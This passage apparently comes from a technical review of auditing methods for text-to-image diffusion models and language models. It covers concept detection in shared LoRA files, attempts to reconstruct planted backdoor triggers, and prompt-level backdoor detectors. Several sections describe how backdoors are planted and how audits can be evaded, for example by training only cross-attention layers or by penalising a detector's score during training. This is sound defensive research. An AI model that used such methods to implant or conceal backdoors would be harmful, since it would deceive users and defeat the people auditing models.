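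A failed search is weak evidence that a concept is absent if the search often misses concepts that are present. Suppose STEREO leaves every object in the model and UnlearnDiffAtk finds only 6 per cent of them. Even if the search never gave a false positive, a failure would raise the probability of the object's absence from 50 to only about 52 per cent.

To learn more from a failed search, the auditor can hide a second concept in the same model, for example by changing only how the model responds to that concept's name, and check that the search finds it. If it does, failing to find the original concept is better evidence that it was removed, but only if the erasure method would have hidden the original in a similar way.

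## Shared LoRA files with missing trigger words

A LoRA is a small file of weight changes that adds a concept or style to a base model. Users share these files on platforms such as Civitai. Yuan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 100,200 LoRA models on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger words.

An auditor in this setting has the LoRA, the base model and a few pictures of a suspected concept, such as an actress, and needs to find out whether the LoRA can generate pictures of her. Yuan and colleagues compared two gradient searches, PEZ and UnlearnDiffAtk, with their own method, PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing), which needs neither a working prompt nor a generated picture.

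### Trigger words on Civitai

Many of the trigger words that uploaders do list are not English words. Some are strings such as "ohwx" and "sks", which are easy to attach to a new concept because they have little meaning of their own. Yuan and colleagues also found that many triggers had low CLIP similarity to the model's sample pictures, so even the correct trigger may give little indication of what the model draws.

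They describe strings like "ohwx" as outside the model's vocabulary, but CLIP's tokeniser splits such strings into tokens that are in the vocabulary. A search over real tokens could therefore find these strings, though CLIP similarity would not guide the search towards them.

Some LoRAs change the style of every picture, and others respond to ordinary words, so a missing trigger word doesn't always mean that the uploader withheld one. The survey shows only what uploaders wrote down, which may differ from what their models require.

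### Comparing the LoRA with its base model

PAIA uses the denoising loss without optimising anything. A model fine-tuned on pictures of a character should predict the noise in new pictures of that character better than the base model does. With $W$ for the base weights and $W'$ for the fine-tuned weights, PAIA measures

$$\Delta_t=\lVert\epsilon_{W'}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_W(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

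and divides it by the base model's error, so that different time steps are comparable. Suppose the base model's error on a picture is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.17. The result is −15 per cent. For an unrelated picture, the error might go from 0.20 to 0.202, a change of +1 per cent.

The auditor doesn't know the training captions, so PAIA generates captions with an image-captioning model. A poor caption causes the most error in the early, noisy steps, where the prompt has the most influence. Those are also the steps where $\Delta_t$ best separates learned concepts from others. PAIA therefore uses the base model's cross-attention layers in the first half of generation, with the fine-tuned versions of all other layers. In the second half, it uses all the fine-tuned weights.

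Yuan and colleagues report that this swap improved the results in most cases. PAIA did almost as well with its own captions as with the training prompts, and only slightly worse with an empty prompt or a random list of phrases such as "soft light" and "best quality".

If a LoRA changes only the cross-attention layers, replacing them with the originals gives back the base model, so $\Delta_t$ is exactly zero for every picture in the first half. PAIA would then have to rely on the second half, where the signal is weaker. An uploader who wanted to avoid detection could train the LoRA this way.

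To identify unusual values of $\Delta_t$, PAIA measures $\Delta_t$ on about 100 pictures of other concepts and trains an isolation forest on the results. This algorithm splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate one picture from the rest, which is fewer for unusual pictures. PAIA classifies a concept as learned by the model if the concept's pictures are outliers.

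The choice of algorithm greatly affects accuracy. On the celebrity models, the isolation forest was right 92 per cent of the time, while a Gaussian mixture model given the same kind of measurements was right only 53 per cent of the time because it flagged almost everything. An isolation forest also ignores whether the error rose or fell, so it could flag pictures that the fine-tuned model handles unusually badly. An auditor should check that the error fell.

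### The controlled experiment

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 celebrities and ten cartoon characters with rank-64 LoRAs. They trained on half of each concept's pictures and kept the rest for the audit, about ten per celebrity. Some models learned one concept and others two or three. Another group used trigger words unrelated to the concept, as a simple imitation of a backdoor. The paper reports 320 models in total, but the groups it lists add up to 240.

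PEZ and UnlearnDiffAtk only produce prompts, so the pictures generated from those prompts have to be judged separately. Yuan and colleagues did this with either CLIP or an image classifier they had trained on the celebrities. They also tried using a plain caption of the target picture as the prompt, with no search.

The table gives the results for celebrities with normal triggers. Its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, which match a test of 50 concepts that fine-tuning had added and 50 that it had not.

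| Method | Accuracy | Present concepts found (of 50) | Absent concepts flagged (of 50) | Seconds per concept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caption, classifier | 53% | 3 | 0 | 75 |
| Caption, CLIP | 57% | 16 | 9 | 76 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, classifier | 58% | 46 | 38 | 2,010 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, CLIP | 51% | 49 | 48 | 1,560 |
| PEZ, classifier | 75% | 38 | 13 | 1,162 |
| PEZ, CLIP | 59% | 40 | 31 | 933 |
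| PAIA | 92% | 47 | 5 | 54 or 483 |

With the classifier, UnlearnDiffAtk had a recall of 92 per cent but a precision of 55 per cent, which makes its answer almost useless. For every 100 concepts that are present, it correctly flags 92, and at that precision it also makes about 75 false flags. If equal numbers of concepts are present and absent, it therefore flags about three quarters of the absent ones.

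PAIA's false-positive rate was about 10 per cent on 50 absent concepts. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 21 per cent.

Accuracy was similar for the other groups of models. In this table, all the prompt methods use the classifier.

| Method | Celebrities, normal trigger | Celebrities, unrelated trigger | Cartoons, normal trigger | Cartoons, unrelated trigger |
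|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caption | 53% | 75% | 79% | 85% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 58% | 57% | 60% | 56% |
| PEZ | 75% | 82% | 77% | 83% |
| PAIA | 92% | 94% | 92% | 92% |

For the cartoon characters, a plain caption did slightly better by this measure than PEZ's gradient search, and it took about 77 seconds instead of 1,053.

The caption results also cast doubt on how well the unrelated triggers imitate a backdoor. In a working backdoor, the concept should not appear until somebody uses the trigger. Yet in models with unrelated triggers, captions, which don't contain the trigger, brought up 60 per cent of the celebrities and 84 per cent of the cartoon characters.

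Captions found only 6 per cent of the celebrities when the trigger was normal. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models memorise concepts with unrelated triggers more strongly. Alternatively, when the trigger has no connection to the face, the model may learn more of the face through ordinary words in the captions, such as "woman" or "smiling". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

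### Why the prompt searches gave so many false positives

Some of the errors came from the judge rather than the search. PEZ flagged 31 absent celebrities when paired with CLIP and 13 when paired with the classifier. Yuan and colleagues' classifier was 89.2 per cent accurate on real photographs of the celebrities, but such classifiers do worse on generated pictures.

UnlearnDiffAtk makes this worse because it runs the classifier repeatedly during the search. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier wrongly recognises the target in 3 per cent of pictures and that the search tries 50 prompts. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.97^{50}$, or about 78 per cent. Even a good classifier can therefore produce a false-positive rate as high as the one observed if the search makes enough attempts.

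Some of the concepts labeled "absent" may also have been in the base model already. They were other celebrities or cartoon characters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 can already draw many famous people. If UnlearnDiffAtk finds a prompt that produces one of them, the ability may come from the base model rather than the LoRA. PAIA avoids this problem by subtracting the base model's error. But it would miss a celebrity whom the base model draws well and the LoRA doesn't improve, even though Yuan and colleagues' definition counts her as present.

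A fairer test of gradient search would also run it on the base model, and flag a concept only if the search did clearly better on the fine-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their results show that a successful prompt search is a poor test on its own, but not that gradients are useless for auditing.

PEZ's result is even less connected to gradients from the audited model, because its CLIP loss doesn't involve the U-Net. Of the prompt searches that Yuan and colleagues tested, only UnlearnDiffAtk followed a gradient through the fine-tuned network. They also write that reinforcement learning often fails to find effective prompts for such models, but they didn't test it.

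### How much faster PAIA is

The abstract claims that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods. For celebrities, PAIA took 54 seconds and PEZ with the classifier took 1,162, so PAIA was about 21 times faster. But the 54 seconds don't include the time for measurements on pictures of other concepts. A single audit that includes them took 483 seconds, which makes PAIA about 2.4 times faster than PEZ.

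Those measurements depend on the LoRA's weights, so the auditor can reuse them only to look for more concepts in the same LoRA. Searching one LoRA for ten concepts would take about $429+10\times54=969$ seconds, or 97 per concept, while searching ten LoRAs for one concept would take 483 seconds per LoRA.

By contrast, PEZ's prompt depends on the target picture and CLIP, so the auditor could find it once and reuse it on every LoRA that keeps the same text encoder. The auditor would then only need to generate new pictures with each LoRA and run a classifier, which took about 75 seconds in the caption baseline. PEZ could be several times faster than PAIA, though much less accurate, for a person who wants to know which of 100,000 LoRAs can draw her.

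### Results on community models

Yuan and colleagues also tested PAIA on popular LoRAs from Civitai. They removed duplicates and style models, and used ten pictures of each model's concept and ten unrelated pictures. The abstract mentions 771 community models, but the results by category cover 690. The counts below are again calculated from the reported percentages.

| Category | Models | Own concept found | Unrelated concept flagged |
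|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Celebrities | 174 | 162 | 9 |
| Cartoons | 145 | 140 | 4 |
| Video games | 192 | 187 | 11 |
| Films | 179 | 168 | 15 |
| All | 690 | 657 | 39 |

PAIA found 95 per cent of the concepts and wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of the unrelated ones. This is strong evidence that the method works on files its developers didn't train, but the test may be easier than a real audit. Yuan and colleagues describe the positive examples only as images associated with the concept. If some were the uploader's own sample pictures, made with the LoRA, the model would probably denoise them more easily than independent photographs.

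Many of the errors involved related concepts, such as characters from the same film or by the same creator. An auditor looking for one *Star Wars* character could easily flag a LoRA of another. The measurements on other concepts should therefore include concepts closely related to the target.

A false-positive rate of 5.7 per cent is also a problem for large searches. If 20 of the 100,200 LoRAs could draw a particular singer, PAIA would find about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 5,700 others, so almost all of its flags would be wrong. It could still save a platform a lot of work, because only the flagged files, about 6 per cent of the total, would need to be checked by generating and inspecting pictures.

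PAIA also can't search for an unknown concept, because the auditor must already suspect a specific concept and have pictures of it. It needs the base model too, which is easy to get for a LoRA but harder for a full checkpoint whose uploader doesn't say which model it came from. Yuan and colleagues leave combinations of several LoRAs, and uploaders who try to evade the audit, to future work. Even when PAIA correctly detects a concept, the auditor still doesn't know which words trigger it.

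### Whether the prompt stops mattering in late steps

PAIA uses the full fine-tuned model in the second half of generation because Yuan and colleagues argue that the prompt has little influence there. They support this with measurements and the derivative of cross-attention. They found that in late steps, attention settles almost entirely on the start marker, and the part of the derivative that describes shifts in attention falls towards zero.

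The mathematical argument is incomplete, because the derivative also has a term for the content that a token contributes. If token $k$ already has all the attention, then $a_k=1$ and $o=v_k$, and the formula becomes

$$do=dp_k W_V .$$

The attention term has vanished, but the content term is at its largest. The paper's bound has the same problem because it includes $\lVert W_V\rVert$, which doesn't shrink in late steps. So concentrated attention doesn't make the output insensitive to the text embedding in general.

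The conclusion can still hold because of which token gets the attention. Yuan and colleagues write that the start marker usually carries the most meaning in a prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it carries none, because its output vector $p_1$, and so its value $v_1$ in a given layer, is the same for every prompt. Since the attention weights sum to one,

$$o-v_1=\sum_{j>1}a_j\,(v_j-v_1),\qquad \lVert o-v_1\rVert\le(1-a_1)\max_{j>1}\lVert v_j-v_1\rVert .$$

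If the start marker gets 98 per cent of the attention, all the words and padding together can move the output at most 2 per cent of the way from the start marker's value, $v_1$, towards the most distant value. For example, suppose the values are single numbers, with $v_1=1$, and one other token has value 5 and weight 0.02. The output is 1.08. Changing that token's value to −3 lowers the output by 0.16, to 0.92. Changing the start marker's value by 1 would move the output by 0.98, but no prompt can change that value.

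The bound applies only while attention stays on the start marker. A different word whose key matched the query much better could draw attention away. In the example, multiplying the second token's unnormalised weight by 49 would give the two tokens equal attention and raise the output from 1.08 to 3. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues are averages over many models, so they don't rule out a trigger that works like this. Mahajan and colleagues provide some independent support for the general pattern, since they found that in late steps the denoising loss hardly differed between a correct prompt and an unrelated one.

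The late steps matter much more for an unrestricted embedding search, because the search can change the start marker's vector, which affects the output at nearly full strength. A soft prompt may therefore control details in the late steps that no typed prompt could.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than PAIA's description suggests, which is that ordinary prompts usually matter less in the late steps of generation but still have some effect. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion* (Styborski, 2025) reports that learning in Textual Inversion concentrates on less noisy samples, which are the late steps. Textual Inversion can't change the start marker, so its placeholder must have some effect there. That effect may be small, since a word that changes the picture only slightly at a given step can still receive a useful training signal from it, particularly over thousands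 of updates.

### What someone can learn from the weights alone

Anyone with a LoRA and a few photographs of somebody could use PAIA to test whether the file contains that person's likeness, without the captions or the trigger. The photographs don't have to come from the training set, because in the controlled experiment PAIA detected the person from different pictures than those used in training. A woman could use this to find a model that someone made of her without permission, but a stranger could also use it to find out whose pictures went into an anonymous file, even if the uploader would rather keep that private. Yuan and colleagues tested celebrities, so it is still uncertain how well this works for private individuals.

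Membership inference has the more demanding goal of determining whether one exact picture was in the training data. Yuan and colleagues accept that a positive result would be strong evidence of a concept, but consider such methods impractical for large audits because they need many queries and a lot of training data for comparison.

An auditor can also get information from the file without any pictures. A LoRA stores each weight change $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices. In a cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a token with vector $p_j$ has its key changed by $p_j\,\Delta W_K$. At rank 64, this change depends on at most 64 of the vector's 768 directions. An auditor could run the whole vocabulary through the text encoder and rank the tokens by how much the LoRA changes their keys and values. Common caption words might well rank above the trigger, so the ranking would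 need testing on LoRAs with known triggers.

Inspecting the weights is most attractive when the suspected images are illegal, because the auditor must not generate more of them and may not be allowed to hold examples. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) starts from this restriction and assumes that uploaders may disguise their prompts. It proposes combining embedding analysis, a classifier of the denoising process, parameter inspection and a neural network that encodes the weights, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

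## Planted triggers: can the trigger be reconstructed?

An uploader may leave out a trigger word by accident, but someone who plants a backdoor has a reason to keep the trigger secret. Trigger inversion means using optimisation to reconstruct a secret trigger from the model alone. Researchers developed it for classifiers, and there is little evidence so far that it works for text triggers in diffusion models. Most current defences solve the easier problem of judging whether a prompt submitted by a user contains a trigger.

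### Kinds of text trigger

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, by Zhai, Li and colleagues, tests the defence NaviT2I on eight backdoors, with triggers ranging from an invisible character to a whole sentence. Whether a gradient search over tokens could find such a trigger depends on its form and on which part of the model the attacker changed.

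BadT2I, an attack that poisons the training data, can use a zero-width space as its trigger. In one version, this character makes the model change a small patch of the picture. Readers can't see the character in the prompt, but the tokeniser turns it into a token, so a token search could find it. The search would need example pictures of the patch and a denoising loss computed only over that area, since the rest of the picture depends on the rest of the prompt.

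Rickrolling replaces a Latin letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "o". The attacker retrains the text encoder so that a prompt with this letter gets nearly the same text embedding as a target prompt. An auditor can therefore search for the trigger by minimizing the distance between the encoder's output and the embedding of the suspected target, without running the U-Net. An auditor looking for a single character would not need gradients, because trying all 49,408 tokens one at a time would take only one encoder pass per token. The auditor can also compare the encoder with CLIP's original weights, which Stable Diffusion 1.x uses unchanged. A difference would show that somebody retrained the encoder, though people also do this for harmless reasons.

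VillanDiffusion can use a made-up word, "mignneko", as its trigger, which the tokeniser splits into "mign" and "neko". A search that minimises the denoising loss on the target picture could in principle find both tokens, but one correct token may not lower the loss without the other.

EvilEdit edits the cross-attention matrices so that an ordinary phrase, "beautiful cat", produces something else. A search may miss the phrase even though both words are common, because many innocent words also produce the target. If the phrase made the model draw a dog, a search with the plain denoising loss on pictures of dogs would probably return "dog". The loss has to favour words that produce a dog in the suspect model but not in a clean one. The same is true for backdoors that add an attribute when two common words appear together.

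A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a string. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, a backdoor that responds to any sentence with a particular meaning, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The attack edits the key and value matrices of cross-attention using 11 paraphrases, and in the paper's test all 100 new paraphrases triggered the backdoor. A token search with the same loss as for EvilEdit might find one wording that works, but the auditor would then have to vary that wording to learn which parts of its meaning matter.

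Chen and colleagues argue that defenders can find word triggers by trying candidate strings, but that this would not work for a semantic trigger. However, trying every string is practical only for single tokens, and the defences they cite test given prompts instead of listing possible triggers.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion looks for a short sequence of tokens that produces a suspected target whatever the rest of the prompt says:

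$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau\in\mathcal V^k}\ \mathbb E_x\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x\oplus\tau),\,y\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $x\oplus\tau$ is that prompt with $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ inserted, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the target $y$. Averaging over many prompts rules out tokens that work only in one sentence. Gradient-ranked token replacement can optimise $\tau$.

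A classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, so the auditor can run the search once for each, but a diffusion model's target can be any object, style or patch. An auditor who doesn't know the target has no $y$ to put in the loss.

Attackers can put the trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise instead of its prompt. BlackMirror mentions two defences against such attacks, Elijah and TERD. A noise trigger is a pattern of continuous numbers, so a gradient search can adjust it directly without having to turn the result into words. Reconstructing noise triggers is therefore little evidence that text triggers can be reconstructed.

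Zhai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reconstructing text triggers to the vast search space and the several connected parts of a text-to-image model. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two reasons. Neither of these papers nor the BlackMirror paper reports a search that recovered a planted text trigger from a diffusion model alone. In its test on LoRAs with unrelated triggers, PAIA detected the concepts but not the triggers.

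If the auditor has example pictures of the target and a clean version of the model, a suitable loss would be

$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb E_{x,z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c(x\oplus\tau))\rVert_2^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c(x\oplus\tau))\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\theta'$ is the suspect model and $\theta$ the clean one. PAIA computes a similar difference for a fixed caption, while this search would change the tokens to make it as negative as possible. The word "dog" helps both models predict the noise in a picture of a dog, so it gains little, while "beautiful cat" helps only the suspect model. Without a target, the auditor could instead maximise the difference between the two models' noise predictions, much like the reward suggested earlier for reinforcement learning. None of these papers tests either loss.

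### Why the gradient may be too small

Even with the right target, the gradient may not lead to the trigger. Suppose a backdoor responds with strength $r=m_1m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the first position matches "mign" and the second matches "neko". The derivative of $r$ with respect to $m_1$ is $m_2$. If the second position holds an unrelated token with $m_2=0.01$, the gradient towards "mign" is a hundredth of what it would be with "neko" already in place. If the trigger has four tokens and the other three positions each match at 0.01, the gradient is a millionth of what it would be with those three tokens in place.

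Attackers have a reason to make a real network behave like a simple product, because a backdoor that responds to half its trigger will go off by accident and be noticed. Zhai and colleagues note that attacks therefore typically require all the trigger tokens to appear together. SemBD's training includes a step that suppresses the response to incomplete triggers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this step reduced the share of incomplete prompts that set off the backdoor from 77.8 per cent to 3.0 per cent. The suppression also removes much of the partial signal that a gradient search needs.

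Some of that signal remains in SemBD. The 3.0 per cent figure comes from fragments of the kind that the training suppressed. When Chen and colleagues instead removed one element from the new test prompts, the backdoor still responded to 17.8 per cent of those without the scene and 14.5 per cent of those without the action. Many different wordings also activate the backdoor. A search might therefore find a semantic trigger more easily than an arbitrary string, although the SemBD experiments did not include a search.

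### Triggers that nobody planted

If a search finds a token sequence that forces a concept, the auditor still has to show that somebody planted it. *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such sequences in unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tokens look meaningless, but adding them to almost any prompt moves the picture towards a chosen subject or style.

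Their method is called SGS. For the target "oil painting", it takes ordinary captions about people and makes a second version of each that asks for an oil painting. It then searches for tokens that, when added to the ordinary caption, bring its text embedding close to that of the second version:

$$L=\sum_i\left[1-\cos\bigl(\mathcal E(x_i\oplus\tau),\,\mathcal E(\hat x_i)\bigr)\right].$$

$\mathcal E$ is the text encoder, $x_i$ is a caption and $\hat x_i$ is the version that names the style. SGS uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens and excludes words related to the target so that the search can't return "painting". Zhai and colleagues searched with 1,000 captions and tested the results on 1,000 others from COCO.

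The success score measures how much the added tokens increased a picture's CLIP similarity to a description of the target. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the same increase as asking for the target in plain words.

| Target | Four random tokens | Two found tokens | Three found tokens | Four found tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oil painting | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Winter snow | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

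The search also used CLIP as its text encoder, so the CLIP scores could be too high, but people judged the pictures similarly. For each of 100 pairs, evaluators chose the picture that showed the target more strongly, and a tie counted as half a point. Pictures made with the four-token oil-painting trigger scored 97 against the originals, the same as pictures from prompts that asked for an oil painting. For snow, the trigger scored 90 and the prompts that asked for snow scored 94. The tokens also worked at positions other than the one used in the search.

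Like planted triggers, these sequences are short, look meaningless and work in many prompts, so an auditor who found one in a suspect model could easily mistake it for a backdoor. As with any working prompt, the auditor should test the sequence in a clean version of the model, and should also repeat the whole search there. Without a clean version for comparison, the auditor can't conclude that a sequence was planted just because it works.

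SGS itself would miss many backdoors because its loss involves only the text encoder. EvilEdit and SemBD don't change the encoder, so with the same settings SGS would return the same tokens for the backdoored model and the clean one.

### Flagging a prompt

Most published defences start from a prompt. Flagging means deciding whether the prompt contains a trigger, and locating means identifying which words act as the trigger. Neither can find a trigger from the model alone, because someone has to supply a prompt that contains it.

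NaviT2I flags prompts by removing one word at a time. It replaces each token, except for common words such as "the", with padding and measures how much the U-Net's activations change in the first denoising step. Some words naturally change the text more than others, so NaviT2I divides by the change in the text embedding:

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert\mathcal E(c)-\mathcal E(c_k)\rVert_2},\qquad S=\frac{\max_k V_k}{\operatorname{mean}(V')} .$$

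Here $c_k$ is the prompt without token $k$, $\delta$ is the activation change summed over layers, and $V'$ is the set of values below the 75th percentile. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the four in $V'$ average 1.0. The score is then 4.0, and the prompt looks suspicious.

The score falls when the trigger is spread over several words. If the six values are 1.0, 1.0, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the lowest four average 2.4 and the score is only 1.7, although four words now have a strong effect. This may be why NaviT2I does worse on long triggers. Zhai and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.0 for BadT2I's invisible character and 89.7 for its sentence trigger. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing would give 50. NaviT2I averaged 96.3 over all eight attacks, and the best earlier method averaged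 78.0.

Li and colleagues take a different approach in a method called SET. They multiply all the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and measure how much the cross-attention output changes. With the earlier notation, a small change in $\lambda$ from 1 changes the output by approximately

$$(\lambda-1)\sum_j a_j(s_j-\bar s)\,v_j,\qquad \bar s=\sum_i a_i s_i .$$

The change is large when the tokens with unusual scores also have unusual values, and an implanted backdoor can alter this relationship. SET learns the normal pattern of changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags prompts that fall outside it. The paper's theorem covers only values of $\lambda$ close to 1, while the experiments use 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. In the earlier two-token example, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 raises the output from 1.4 to 2.57, and a $\lambda$ of 20 lowers it from 1.4 to 1.00. These changes are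 large, so the method's support comes from its results rather than the theorem.

SET's AUROC averaged 95.1 over five attacks, compared with 85.0 for NaviT2I. The largest gain was on IBA, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, where SET scored 92.9 and NaviT2I 54.9. But SET classified only 64.9 per cent of the IBA prompts and 65.1 per cent of the EvilEdit prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. It ranked the prompts fairly well but set the threshold between clean and suspicious in the wrong place, and an auditor who has no triggered examples can't easily correct it.

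SET's EvilEdit test may also be easier than it looks. Every triggered prompt mentioned a cat, while the clean prompts were random COCO captions, so a detector could tell some of them apart by subject alone. Zhai and colleagues used prompts about cats for both groups.

BlackMirror needs only the pictures, because it looks for visual content that the prompt does not explain and that persists when parts of the prompt change. It therefore describes what the backdoor does without naming the trigger, although objects it can delete from the prompt without losing the effect are unlikely to be part of the trigger. Li and colleagues report an average F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts found with the share of flags that are correct, of 89.5 for BlackMirror, 87.1 for NaviT2I and 72.3 for UFID, an earlier method that also needs only pictures. NaviT2I wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of clean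 prompts, compared with 15.1 per cent for BlackMirror.

### Locating the trigger in a prompt

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, which flags prompts and locates triggers. NDDL summarises the attention, the latent and the predicted noise at each denoising step as a short vector $r_t$. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next vector $\hat r_{t+1}$ from the current one. If the prediction error is unusually large over any short run of steps, NDDL flags the prompt.

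To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and measures how far the anomaly score falls:

$$C_i=S(p)-\operatorname{median}_{v}\,S\bigl(p^{(i\to v)}\bigr).$$

$S(p)$ is the score of the original prompt $p$, and $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ replaced by $v$. A large fall in the score suggests that word $i$ belongs to the trigger. The table gives exact trigger recovery, the percentage of triggered prompts in which the method identified every trigger token.

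| Kind of trigger | NDDL | NaviT2I | T2IShield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One token | 98.8 | 96.8 | 86.8 |
| Several tokens | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.3 |
| Special character | 96.0 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Sentence | 89.2 | 81.5 | 73.8 |

T2IShield is an earlier method that looks for unusual attention patterns. NDDL's scores are high, but every prompt in this test already contained the trigger. Picking one word out of perhaps ten is much easier than picking it out of 49,408 tokens, so the scores are not evidence that NDDL could reconstruct a trigger from the model alone. NDDL did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a transformer instead of a U-Net, where it fully recovered a Rickrolling trigger in 87.5 per cent of prompts.

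The AUROC values in these papers are hard to compare. On EvilEdit, NaviT2I scores 85.5 in its own paper, 70.8 in the SET paper and 95.5 in the NDDL paper. The attack is the same, but the prompts differ, as does the model version in one case. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. The papers also differ on when a backdoor is easiest to detect. NaviT2I uses only the first of 50 steps, while NDDL worked best in steps 16 to 30 and worst before that. Both can be right, because NaviT2I compares a prompt with and without a word, and NDDL compares one prompt with normal behaviour.

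An auditor could look for an unknown trigger by running these methods on a large collection of ordinary prompts. NaviT2I takes 1.24 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090, so 100,000 prompts would take about 35 hours. It would wrongly flag about 9,300 of them at the false-positive rate Li and colleagues measured. This search might find "beautiful cat", which people type by chance, but it is unlikely to find "mignneko" or a zero-width space.

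Reconstruction might not find a semantic trigger either. In tests by Chen and colleagues, NaviT2I flagged 12.0 per cent of the prompts that set off SemBD, barely more than the 9.8 per cent it flagged on a clean model. The two versions of T2IShield flagged 25.8 and 2.0 per cent. But SemBD's target contained several objects, which spread the model's attention. When the target was a single object, T2IShield flagged 100 and 98 per cent, so SemBD had evaded it mainly because of the target, not the semantic trigger. NaviT2I still flagged only 34 per cent.

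### Two results from language models

Researchers have made more direct attempts to find unknown triggers in language models. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned a certain topic. One model, for example, refused to answer any prompt about fruit.

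They then searched for a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations while it reads an ordinary prompt. They minimised the cross-entropy of the known reply to find a vector that made that reply likely. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. The best version built the vector out of a few such features from the start.

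This recovered the trigger in all three toy models. In one, the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language, and the researcher who found it knew only the reply. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. A simpler method, which ranks features by a single gradient, found only snow when the prompts mentioned neither topic. After Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit. This is consistent with the product $m_1m_2$, where the gradient towards one half of a trigger grows once the other half is present. A search for a text trigger in a diffusion model could work the same way, if either half gives enough signal to be found first.

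The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model give this warning, but their features had no recognisable connection to peanuts. As with optimised text embeddings, the auditor had a vector that worked but could not translate it into the trigger. Qin and colleagues also note that the replies in the toy cases were fixed strings that hinted at the trigger, which may have made the task easier.

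*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the model's weights instead of searching for an input. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average over several clean fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked highest of 49,152 tokens.

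In two small language models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method found none of the triggers in eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Freezing the early layers during training and then adding random changes of a normal size to them also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

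By comparison, gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition on language models, recovered only about 16 per cent of the triggers. The organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random. Khilar cites this as evidence that the problem is hard even in models whose input and output are both text.

Neither paper tests a diffusion model. Ranking tokens by how much a LoRA changes their keys and values can put common caption words near the top. Khilar's comparison with clean fine-tunes could filter these words out, since they should also rank high in clean LoRAs. An auditor could collect clean LoRAs for the same base model fairly easily, but an attacker who knows about the comparison might defeat it here too.
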